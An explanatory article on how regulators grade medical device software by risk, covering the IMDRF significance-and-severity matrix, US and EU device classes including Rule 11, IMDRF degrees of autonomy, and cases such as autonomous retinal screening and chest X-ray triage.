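# Risk tiers and autonomy levels for AI, drawn from medical device software regulation

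## How regulators decide how much scrutiny medical software gets

Governments check medical devices such as pacemakers, blood tests and X-ray machines both before they reach the market and while they are in use. Medical device regulation also covers software-only products, such as a program that looks for signs of breast cancer in an image. Regulators grade each product by the harm it could do, and the grade determines how much evidence the maker must collect and whether anyone reviews it before sale. Regulators are now trying to fit generative AI (models that produce text, images or other new content) into this system. The grading method could also be used to sort AI systems outside medicine.

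### What makes software a medical device

The US definition of a medical device is in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for an advisory committee, reproduces it. A device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. An article intended to affect the structure or function of the body also counts, unless it works mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as a drug does.

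How much scrutiny medical software gets depends on its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients for which the maker offers it. European law calls this the "intended purpose." The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. Officials can infer that intent from what the company says about the product, from its design, or from the circumstances in which the company distributes it, so a sentence in the terms of service doesn't settle the intended use by itself.

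The same code can therefore count as a device or not, depending on who it is sold to and for what purpose. If a company sells doctors a model that discusses medical cases as a training aid, the FDA would probably not treat it as a device. If the company offers the same model to patients as a way to find out what is wrong with them, it becomes a device of the kind the agency most wants to oversee. A change of audience can also mean that a product that has already passed review needs another one. According to the FDA, a maker who moves a device from prescription to over-the-counter sale would likely have to submit it again, because a layperson may need quite different directions to use it safely.

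Congress has also excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016: software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to any disease, keeping patient records, and storing, transferring or displaying certain data. Some software that advises clinicians is also excluded, on conditions that include the clinician being able to review the basis for the advice independently. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements on some other products that may be devices, because it considers their risk low. This policy is known as enforcement discretion, and it covers, for example, an app that gives psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" for coping with anxiety.

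These boundaries affect many products. Tens of thousands of apps are marketed for monitoring or supporting mental health, and the FDA noted in November 2025 that most of those on sale are consumer wellness apps it has never reviewed. It had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. The gap is presumably due partly to what makers chose to claim about their products.

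### A shared vocabulary without legal force

Much of the language for discussing these products comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) defines the term in its title as software that serves one or more medical purposes without being part of a hardware medical device. Software that lets an ordinary smartphone show MRI scans for diagnosis qualifies. The code that drives an infusion pump doesn't, because the pump needs it to work, and regulators treat it as part of the pump. Software that encrypts a scanner's data or books appointments doesn't qualify either, because it has no medical purpose.

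The IMDRF cannot bind anyone. Its 2014 document is best known for a matrix that sorts software by what its output is for and how ill the patient is, but the group wrote that regulators would have to do more work before using the approach for regulatory purposes. The IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which also covers software inside hardware, carries the disclaimer that its content "is not regulation or guidance." The FDA's web page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* similarly describes the forum's quality-management principles as something for regulators to adopt within their own frameworks. The IMDRF supplies a common way to describe a product, and each country decides what to require of the maker based on that description.

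### Harm through information

Medical device rules developed around physical objects. The IMDRF noted in 2014 that existing regulations for software focused largely on programs embedded in hardware, and on factors such as energy or substances entering the body, how invasive a device is, how close it comes to sensitive organs and how long it stays in use.

Medical software usually harms patients indirectly, through the information it provides. If a program misses a tumor, the injury comes later, after a doctor has read the result and sent the patient home. The IMDRF calls the source of such harm an information-related hazard: information that is wrong, late, inappropriate or missing, and that a person or another machine then relies on. Bad output can do physical harm directly when software acts on the body without anyone in between, for instance by controlling how much of a drug a patient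 receives.

Medical software causes harm through the decisions people make with it, so an assessor can't judge how dangerous it is from the program alone. An incorrect heart-rate reading matters far more to a nurse adjusting a drip than to a jogger. Regulators therefore give intended use a lot of weight, and the IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices. The forum also suggests counting a loss of effectiveness as harm. Its example is a decision-making system into which someone has introduced an unwanted bias, which makes the decisions worse even if an assessor can't identify an injured patient.

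Probability is harder to assess than severity. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a valve will stick, but the IMDRF found no broad agreement on how to quantify the chance that software will fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1, in effect assuming that the software will fail, and then estimating the chance of harm from other factors where possible. These might include whether the user would notice the mistake. This approach shifts attention from how good the program is to what happens when it is wrong, which an assessor can begin to work out before anyone has tested the product.

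A software maker can also release thousands of copies in a day, many of which end up beyond its control, and it often depends on users to install corrections. A fault in a diagnostic program is present in every copy of that version, while a fault in an infusion pump may affect only that pump.

### What a higher class costs

A medical device's regulatory class determines what the law requires of its maker, based on a judgment about the device's risk. The United States has three classes: Class I for low-risk devices, Class II for moderate-risk devices and Class III for high-risk devices. All three normally carry what the FDA calls general controls, which require the maker to register its business, list the device, report adverse events and run a quality system. Class I devices usually face no other requirements and no review before sale. For Class II, the FDA can add special controls for a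 particular type of device, such as clinical data, software specifications or label warnings.

The FDA reviews devices before sale through one of three routes. Most moderate-risk products use premarket notification, known as 510(k) after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market. A new kind of product with low to moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker files a De Novo request asking the FDA to classify it. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

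Nearly all the AI devices the FDA has authorized are in the middle risk class. The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 AI-enabled devices authorized since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most came through the 510(k) route, which may be harder for generative products to use. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA thought that even if a generative device had the same intended use as a conventional predicate, the new technology would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. That would undercut the claim of equivalence that the 510(k) route requires.

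Even an app can need extensive clinical evidence. For digital mental health devices, the FDA looks for well-controlled prospective trials, usually randomized because many participants in behavioral health studies improve on a placebo. The maker then has to build a sham version of its app that matches the real one in everything but the therapeutic element, including how long and how often people use it, so that participants can't guess which one they have.

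The expense continues after launch. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so significant changes generally require a new submission. In 2022, Congress loosened this requirement for companies that know what they will change. It authorized predetermined change control plans, in which the maker describes planned modifications and the FDA reviews them along with the product.

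The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most Class I products declare their own compliance. From Class IIa upward, a notified body (an independent organization designated by a national authority) assesses the maker's quality system and technical documentation, more closely as the class rises. The regulation as adopted placed programs that supply information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in at least Class IIa, so few of them can avoid outside review under that rule. It placed them in Class III if such a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration of health.

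These classes are not the same as IMDRF categories, although both use Roman numerals. The IMDRF compared its categories to the protection classes for lasers, which indicate a level of impact but do not by themselves determine what a regulator must do. The IMDRF also advises makers to categorize software before they put risk controls in place, so that a promised safeguard cannot lower the category. The FDA, by contrast, says that how far a maker can mitigate the risks may affect the level of regulatory control. Which practice a regulator follows could matter a good deal for AI products, because their makers rely heavily on safeguards.

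### Models and the products built on them

A general-purpose model, which device regulators usually call a "foundation model," is one that can do many tasks its developer has not listed in advance. The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), explains that developers can adapt such models to a broad range of tasks, including health care functions they were not originally built for. The FDA adds that the data behind these models are often so extensive that even the developers cannot know everything the data contain.

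Users interact with a deployed system, which consists of the model, its built-in instructions, the documents it can retrieve, the safeguards around it, the code that coordinates its steps, and the user interface. The same model can be part of very different systems. In an example from the FDA, one foundation model underlies both a product that identifies tumor tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report with the user. A mistake by the first could lead to a wrong diagnosis, while the effect of a mistake by the chatbot depends on who is using it and what they do next.

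American regulators apply their requirements to the deployed system. The FDA considers foundation models generally not intended to be medical devices, but a company that builds one into a product with a medical purpose may well be making a device. That company is responsible for the device's safety even though it doesn't control how the model develops, much as manufacturers already are when they use other off-the-shelf software. The FDA took the same position in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), interprets the paper as making clear that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model itself. The consultancy Innolitics,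 in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), quotes the underlying principle that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

The legal line between a medical device and the AI model inside it is clearer than the technical one. The model's developer can update it without the device maker requesting a change. The model also influences what the product refuses to answer and how it formats its replies, while the company that sells the device may know little about the training data. As a partial remedy, the FDA has suggested letting model developers voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite. Hall Render stresses that such a file would not clear the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to prove its own product.

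There is little precedent for generative AI devices. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025 and which has a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative AI device. By Innolitics' description, UpDoc puts a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, and the FDA reserves the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. Whether or not UpDoc counts, its maker had restricted the model enough to say what the product was for.

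Most general-purpose assistants have no such limit on their use. A person can ask one for help with a cover letter and, a minute later, ask whether chest pain warrants a trip to the hospital. The developer may not have offered it specifically for either purpose. The FDA acknowledged in 2024 that it may struggle to classify a generative device whose intended use is not well defined. The judgment of harm, the device's class and the evidence required all depend on the stated use, so it is unclear whether this method can grade a product that has no single stated use.

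## The matrix of output significance and condition severity

The IMDRF matrix assigns a product one of four grades based on a written account of its intended use. The IMDRF published the matrix in September 2014, in document N12. An assessor needs two facts, which the product's maker states in advance: how directly the product's output affects a healthcare decision (its significance) and how serious the patient's situation is (its severity).

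The working group started with a list of sixteen aspects of clinical use that can raise or lower the potential for hazardous situations, from the fragility of the patient to the way the maker distributes the software. Only some of these are clear from a statement of intended use, and the group sorted those into the two factors.

### Three levels of significance

At the highest level, "treat or diagnose," someone or something will act on the output immediately or in the near term. Software treats a patient when it connects to another device, a medicine or some other means of delivering therapy. Diagnosing includes using data to screen for or detect a disease.

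The middle level is "drive clinical management," where the output guides the next test or treatment. The software might help a clinician use a drug or device safely, predict a patient's risk of disease, or contribute to a definitive diagnosis that someone else makes. Software that triages patients or spots early signs of a disease also belongs at this level.

The lowest level is "inform clinical management." At this level, the output sets out options for treatment, diagnosis or prevention, or gathers relevant information on subjects such as the patient, the disease and the available drugs. The IMDRF uses this level for information that will not trigger an immediate or near-term action.

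These definitions combine how soon an action follows with how far the output determines what that action will be. The two usually go together, but a program might give a definitive diagnosis of a slow disease that no one plans to treat for a year. Its role would put it at the top level and its timing at the bottom, and N12 has no rule for choosing between them. It is also hard to distinguish "detecting" a disease (top level) from identifying its "early signs" (middle level).

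### Three levels of severity

A situation is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration in health, or to limit harm to public health. The disease is typically life-threatening and needs major treatment, sometimes so urgently that the user has little time to reflect on the output. Patients may be fragile, such as children, and the IMDRF expects users to be trained specialists.

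In a serious situation, accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions such as a biopsy, or timely treatment is important to limit irreversible long-term effects. The disease progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable. It doesn't require major treatment, and treatment isn't normally urgent. The patients are not fragile, and the users can be specialists or laypeople.

In a non-serious situation, an accurate diagnosis is important but not critical for preventing irreversible harm. The condition develops slowly and predictably. It may have no cure, but minor, usually noninvasive treatment can manage it. The people using the software may not be patients.

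"Severity" covers the disease, who the patients and users are, and how much time the users have to think. The IMDRF reasons that a condition that progresses more slowly gives the user a chance to notice a bad recommendation, so the severity scale already includes an assumption about human checking.

If laypeople will use the software in a serious situation without support from specialized professionals, the maker should treat the situation as critical. This always raises the category by one. There is no similar adjustment for non-serious conditions.

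### The nine cells

| Severity | Inform clinical management | Drive clinical management | Treat or diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

The IMDRF describes category IV as very high impact, III as high, II as medium and I as low. It gives no formula, but simple addition reproduces the whole table. Score significance as 1 for inform, 2 for drive and 3 for treat or diagnose. Score severity as 1 for non-serious, 2 for serious and 3 for critical. Then:

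category = max(1, significance + severity − 2)

Software that drives care in a critical situation, for example, scores 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, which is category III. The minimum of 1 applies only in the top left cell, where the sum would otherwise be 0.

The table is additive, so one step of significance counts the same as one step of severity. A program that treats a minor condition, one that guides care for a serious condition and one that lists options for a critical condition are all in category II. A maker who moves a product to a condition one step more severe can keep its category by making the output one step less significant.

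Software that only informs never rises above category II, however severe the patient's condition, and neither does software for non-serious conditions, however directly it acts. Software that only informs and is for a non-serious condition is in category I, and one step up on either scale would leave it there.

Trading a step on one scale evenly for a step on the other would be justified if each step multiplied the expected harm by roughly the same factor, because adding equal steps then amounts to multiplying harms. N12 contains no measurements to support this. The step from serious to critical can be the difference between a needless biopsy and a death, so it plausibly matters more than the step from "drive" to "diagnose." Other ways of combining the scores would also rank products differently. If an assessor multiplied them, driving care in a serious situation would score 4 and informing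 care in a critical one would score 3, although the matrix puts both in category II.

The IMDRF describes the categories as relative to one another, so category IV ranks above category II, but that doesn't mean it is twice as dangerous.

### What the maker writes down

The maker writes a definition statement in three parts, the first two of which determine the software's category. Part A states the medical purpose using the terms for significance, and part B describes the situation using the terms for severity. Part C describes the core functionality, meaning the critical features the software needs to serve that purpose in that situation. It helps the maker judge whether a later change to the software could alter the category.

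The IMDRF attaches several rules to the statement:

- If the statement covers several situations or conditions, the product takes the highest category that any of them would give.
- If the maker changes the product in a way that changes the statement, the maker has to work out the category again.
- Software keeps its own category when a company connects it to other devices or builds it into a larger system as a module.

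The IMDRF illustrates the highest-category rule with a program that recommends diagnoses from tests of kidney function, cardiac risk, iron levels and anemia. Some of these conditions may be non-serious, but the program falls into category II because others are serious. The rule works well for a product with a short list of uses but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model.

The highest-category rule and the module rule can put the same code in different categories. A program sold for ten conditions gets the highest category that any of them would get. If the company divides the code into ten modules, each with its own statement, most of the modules may qualify for a lower category. N12 doesn't address how finely a maker may divide a product.

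Many of the sixteen aspects never enter the calculation. The category doesn't depend on:

- how usable the software is, or how heavily users rely on it
- whether users can see its inputs and methods
- how strong the clinical evidence is, and how mature the clinical basis
- how complex the underlying clinical model is, and how specific its output is known to be
- how much better the output is than what clinicians had before
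- which platform the software runs on, and how the maker distributes it

The IMDRF still considers these aspects important for safety, but it wants makers to address them through design and testing after they know the category. Two cancer-detection programs with the same definition statement therefore share a category even if one misses three times as many tumors. The matrix has no term for how likely the output is to be wrong, and no separate term for whether a person approves the output before it takes effect. The IMDRF took up the subject of human approval in 2025, when it described degrees of autonomy.

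### Placing real products

The clearest of the more than twenty examples in N12 is software that analyzes brain images of patients with acute stroke. Doctors need to know quickly whether a blocked vessel or a bleed caused the stroke, because the drugs that dissolve a clot can make a bleed worse. The output is a diagnosis, which scores 3. The patient is fragile, the condition is life-threatening and treatment is urgent, so severity also scores 3. The software is therefore in category IV (3 + 3 − 2 = 4).

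Two skin cancer products show how much a product's category depends on how its maker describes the output. The first measures the geometry of a lesion and the surrounding skin, and identifies the lesion as malignant or benign. The IMDRF puts it in category IV. The second takes pictures and tracks the lesion's growth to supplement the other information a clinician uses to make the same judgment. The IMDRF puts it in category III because its maker presents the output as an aid. A busy clinician might rely on both products to about the same degree, but the matrix does not account for this.

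An insulin calculator, which works out a diabetic patient's mealtime dose from carbohydrate intake, blood glucose and expected physical activity, is harder to place. The IMDRF treats it as an aid to treatment in a serious situation, so the calculation is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, or category II. But patients are mostly laypeople, and if they use the software without professional support, the lay-user rule makes the situation critical and moves the product to category III. The IMDRF's explanation doesn't mention this rule, perhaps because the group had supervised patients in mind.

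Some of the IMDRF's examples don't fit its definitions well. One product takes data from sensors worn by elderly people with several chronic conditions, identifies a racing heart or signs of a respiratory infection, and alerts their caregivers. The IMDRF places it in category I, as information for a serious situation that will not trigger prompt action, though caregivers would presumably act on an alert about a racing heart. The definitions also put identifying early signs of disease under "drive" and count a fragile patient population as a mark of a critical situation. An assessor who applied them literally could place the product in category III (2 + 3 − 2 = 3), two categories higher.

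### Category and class in American law

In the United States, a product's regulatory class depends on the type of device, not on the matrix. The FDA reprints the matrix on its website as a "possible" framework that can help makers and regulators identify risk categories more clearly.

An IMDRF category III program can therefore be a US Class II device. The matrix can separate products that the American classes group together.

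### Rule 11 in Europe

European law made much more use of the matrix. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the class of most medical software, and the official guidance on it, published by the European Commission in 2019, explains that legislators introduced the rule partly to mirror the IMDRF's approach. The rule has three parts:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
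- Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in Class I.

Manufacturers classify their own devices by comparing the product's intended purpose with the regulation's 22 classification rules, according to the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Classification of medical devices*. If more than one rule fits, the strictest applies. The 2019 guidance gives the example of melanoma software that controls a laser scanner. Software that only operated the scanner would share its Class IIa classification, but this software also helps diagnose cancer, so Rule 11 puts it in Class III.

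The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member-state representatives, wrote the guidance, known as MDCG 2019-11. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced the current revision on June 17, 2025. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found useful clarifications in it but no substantive changes. A late draft of the revision, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), maps the IMDRF's nine cells to European classes:

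| Severity | Inform clinical management | Drive clinical management | Treat or diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |

Europe keeps the IMDRF's order at the upper end of the scale, where category IV becomes Class III and category III becomes Class IIb, but it puts categories II and I together in Class IIa. If Class IIa counts as 2, IIb as 3 and III as 4, Europe has raised the formula's minimum from 1 to 2. Six of the nine cells are now Class IIa, so a maker can often move its software one step on either scale without any legal effect.

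The table leaves out Class I, which contains little software. According to the Commission's 2019 guidance, the wording about information for medical decisions is broad enough to describe nearly all medical device software. The coordination group's examples of Class I software include an app that helps users conceive by estimating their fertile days and one that turns selected symbols into speech for people with communication disorders.

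The mapping is also more lenient than the text of Rule 11, which has no separate term for significance. Read literally, the rule puts software in Class III whenever a decision based on its information may cause death, even if the software only listed options. Yet the coordination group assigns Class IIa to a program that ranks the available chemotherapy options for patients with BRCA gene variants, which are linked to cancer. Cancer is a critical condition, but the group treats the ranking as merely informing the clinician. A bad choice of chemotherapy could plausibly kill a patient, so a court might classify the program differently. The group acknowledges that its guidance is not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation.

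Regulators using the same two scales can also disagree about where a product belongs. The IMDRF put software that analyzes heart rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat in category II, because it considered the situation serious. The coordination group assigned Class IIb and IMDRF category III to an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and guides the physician's diagnosis, which means it considered the situation critical. The two products are not identical, but their short descriptions don't explain why the categories differ.

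For some products, a rule outside the matrix decides the class. The coordination group describes a cognitive therapy program for depression that diagnoses the patient's state and adapts the treatment by itself. The matrix would put the program in Class IIb because it treats a serious condition. But Rule 22, which covers therapeutic devices whose built-in diagnosis largely determines the patient's care, puts it in Class III, along with automated defibrillators. If a specialist uses the program's output to choose the therapy, the class falls to IIa. Involving the specialist lowers the class by two levels, while moving from "treat" to "drive" in the matrix lowers the category by only one.

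Under the draft revision, each software module with a medical purpose needs its own intended purpose and its own class, as in N12. But the maker must also mark the boundaries between modules clearly, show that the whole configuration is safe, and include any non-medical functions that the medical ones need to work. This makes it harder for a company to lower its regulatory burden by drawing the boundary around a small piece of code.

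### The proposal to revise Rule 11

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, published on December 16, 2025, would amend the device regulations, including Rule 11, to reduce the burden on manufacturers. The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes Rule 11 as heavily criticized because its current wording leaves virtually no medical device software in Class I. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, a Commission official said the aim was to align software classes better with clinical risk and to avoid pushing products into higher classes.

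Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects some software to move to lower classes and sees the main benefit as no longer needing a notified body's assessment. A&O Shearman thinks the amendment could put significantly more software in Class I. *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, a commentary in the Solicitors Journal, instead calls the changes modest because almost all medical software would remain at least in Class IIa. The move from Class IIa to Class I matters most because it generally removes outside review, which a product moved from IIb to IIa would still face.

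The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. Covington had expected no changes to take effect before the end of the year. A working party in the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, began reviewing the text article by article in March 2026. It had almost finished its first reading when the Council reported on its progress, and national delegations broadly supported the proposal's aims.

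Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organizations, warned in response that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the EU's AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect, makers have to apply the current Rule 11, under which Class IIa is the starting point for nearly all medical software.

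## Degrees of autonomy in medical software

The IMDRF set out its degrees of autonomy in document N81 in January 2025. A product's degree of autonomy is how far it can operate without a user directing it, stepping in or overseeing it.

### How autonomy differs from significance

A product can rank high on significance and low on autonomy, or the reverse. Significance depends on what the output is for, such as listing options or diagnosing a disease, while autonomy depends on whether anyone can intervene before the output affects care.

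The stroke software in category IV is an example of high significance and low autonomy. Its output is a diagnosis in a critical situation, but if a doctor reads the result, looks at the scan and then decides whether to give a clot-dissolving drug, the software has no autonomy in the IMDRF's sense. It would still be in category IV if it started the drug itself.

N81 also contains a nearly opposite example, in which a program searches health records for adults who are likely to develop diabetes and suggests more tests or a follow-up visit. The task is not urgent. A clinician reviews every patient the program flags but is not told about those who score below its threshold, so the program decides those cases alone. The IMDRF recognizes that some of these patients could miss useful care, but it thinks the risks may not be especially high because prediabetes is not yet a disease and routine care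 offers other chances to notice it. Assessors could disagree about the program's significance, since the IMDRF calls it a "primary diagnostic" in one place and an aid to diagnosis in another. However, the clinician receives only a suggestion to investigate further.

The two scales are partly linked. The 2014 matrix defines an output that only informs as one that will not trigger prompt action, so the software can do little by itself except filter what people see. The FDA's 2026 grid combines both ideas in a single activity axis, which Innolitics describes as running from non-directive information to fully autonomous action.

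### The four degrees

The IMDRF describes four degrees of autonomy:

- **Non-autonomous:** a user takes the output into account when deciding what to do.
- **Supervised:** the output can affect care without anyone approving it, but a user oversees the software and can intervene or stop it.
- **Conditionally autonomous:** the output affects care without a person's involvement, but only for certain results, inputs or circumstances.
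- **Autonomous:** the output affects the next clinical action or decision without any user intervention.

The first two differ in what happens if the clinician does nothing. Non-autonomous software has no effect until someone acts on its output, whereas supervised software goes ahead with the action. Knowing how often the clinician would catch a mistake requires evidence beyond either label.

The IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy is software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. The clinician can correct the software when it wrongly marks a healthy patient as abnormal, but no clinician reviews the patients it clears, so its safety depends mainly on how rarely it clears someone who is sick. The maker can reduce these errors by having the software clear only high-confidence cases, but clinicians then have more cases to read. The term "conditionally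 autonomous" covers both a program that clears 5% of patients and one that clears 95%, and the IMDRF has no measure for the difference.

How autonomous software is also depends on who counts as the user. The IMDRF suggests that assessors ask whether a user is in the loop and whether that user is a healthcare professional. Suppose an app advises a patient, who decides whether to follow the advice. The app is non-autonomous if the patient is the user, even though no clinician has seen the advice. To address this, the IMDRF says makers can describe autonomy for clinical users specifically.

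### Autonomy in learning and updating

N81 has a separate scale for how software changes after release. It runs from self-learning software, which collects data, retrains and updates itself, to software where the user or the manufacturer controls each update. The IMDRF also asks how far a change reaches, since an update might apply to one patient, one clinic or a whole country.

Autonomy in use and autonomy in learning can vary separately. A program that clears X-rays without a radiologist may run on a model that never changes, while one whose advice a doctor always checks could retrain itself every night. If it does, what the doctor has learned about when to distrust it may no longer apply.

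Products built on someone else's general-purpose model don't fit this scale well. The IMDRF lists the software itself, the user and the manufacturer as possible sources of control over updates, but not the model's developer.

### No tier for autonomy

In N81, the IMDRF suggests that makers consider fifteen features when they describe their software, including its autonomy in use, the patient population, the source of the inputs and how well users can understand the software's logic. The IMDRF doesn't intend the features as a checklist, and it assigns no category or class to any degree of autonomy. N81 supplements the 2014 matrix.

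A maker that removes a clinician's approval step should describe the change, but the IMDRF's N81 has no rule for how much the product's risk category should rise. The IMDRF argues that features interact and may carry unequal weight, so rigid categories may not always be possible or useful. It also warns that adding a trained user doesn't always reduce the hazards. In one example, an app shows trends in heart data to patients with heart failure. Adding their clinicians as users brings in people who can interpret the trends, but the app then has to be clear to two quite different groups.

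This leaves the weighting to regulators, and some already give human involvement a lot of weight, as the European guidance does for the cognitive therapy program.

### Scales for billing and for surgical robots

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a different scale in the codes American doctors use for billing. Its taxonomy took effect in 2022 and has three main grades. Assistive software detects relevant data without analyzing it. Augmentative software analyzes or measures the data. In both cases, a physician still has to interpret the result. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician being involved at the time.

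The AMA divides the autonomous grade into three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or options for managing the condition, and a physician must act to put them into effect. At level II, the software starts the process but alerts the physician, who can override it. At level III, the process goes ahead unless a physician contests it.

Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for surgical robots in *Science Robotics*. At level 0 the surgeon controls every movement, and at level 1 the robot gives some mechanical guidance. At level 2 the robot carries out a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches. At level 3 the robot proposes plans, and the surgeon chooses or approves one. A level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and a level 5 robot could perform a whole operation alone.

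The three scales correspond only roughly:

| IMDRF degree | Closest AMA grade | Closest surgical robot level |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | Assistive, augmentative, autonomous level I | 0, 1 and 3 |
| Supervised | Autonomous level II | 2 and 4 |
| Conditionally autonomous | None | None |
| Autonomous | Autonomous level III | 5 |

The AMA grades software first by who interprets the data, while the IMDRF grades it by whether anyone has to approve the result. A program that makes a diagnosis by itself and then waits for a physician to act is therefore autonomous under the AMA's grades, which are used for billing, but non-autonomous under the IMDRF's N81.

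The word "conditional" is used even less consistently. A conditionally autonomous surgical robot needs a person to approve its plan, while conditionally autonomous software, in the IMDRF's sense, handles some patients without approval. Anyone who borrows one of these terms for AI outside medicine would need to say which meaning they intend.

The robot scale also measures how much the machine decides, from a single task to an entire operation. The IMDRF has no equivalent measure, so software that adjusts one drug within narrow limits and software that manages all of a patient's care would both count as autonomous if nobody could intervene.

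### Retinal screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina in primary care clinics. The FDA authorized it in 2018, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system.

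Abràmoff and colleagues ran the trial behind that decision and published it in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs, and the software determined whether each person had more than mild disease. An independent reading center graded more detailed images of the same eyes to provide the correct answers. The software identified 87.2% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5%.

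At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software would catch about 174 of them and miss 26. It would refer about 74 of the 800 healthy patients and clear the other 726. Of the 752 patients it cleared, 26, or about 3.5%, would have the disease.

The software refers people with a positive result to an eye specialist and advises the others to come back in a year. This resembles the IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy, because a specialist sees only the positive cases. But the clinic acts on both positive and negative results without anyone checking the software's reading, so "autonomous" seems to fit better. The classification depends on whether the specialist's later examination counts as a review of the output or as the next stage of care.

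The harm from a missed case is also limited because diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, and another screening a year later gives the clinic a second chance to find it. The trial therefore supports autonomous screening for one slow disease, with a fixed question and a fixed response to each answer.

### Normal chest X-rays in Europe

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, closely matches the IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy. It writes the final report for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads all the others. Oxipit obtained European certification for it as a Class IIb device in 2022.

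Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The study was retrospective, so the software's results didn't affect anyone's care. Thoracic radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. The software flagged 1,090 of the abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%. It cleared 120 of the normal ones, or 28%, but these made up only 7.8% of all the X-rays.

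The software therefore cleared 130 X-rays, of which 10 were abnormal. That is about 1 in 13, which is much less reassuring than 99.1%, although both figures come from the same results. The researchers considered the findings critical in only one of the 10. The hospital radiologists who originally reported the X-rays missed many more abnormalities than the software did, partly because the software flagged so many images.

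Most of the patients in this study had abnormal X-rays. In a healthier population, such as people having routine checks, the software could clear a larger share of the images, and a smaller share of those it cleared would be abnormal. The same product with the same degree of autonomy could therefore save much more work in one hospital than in another.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has been piloting software from Doctronic that renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes it as an autonomous agent covering 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to TechTarget, the software can process renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed.

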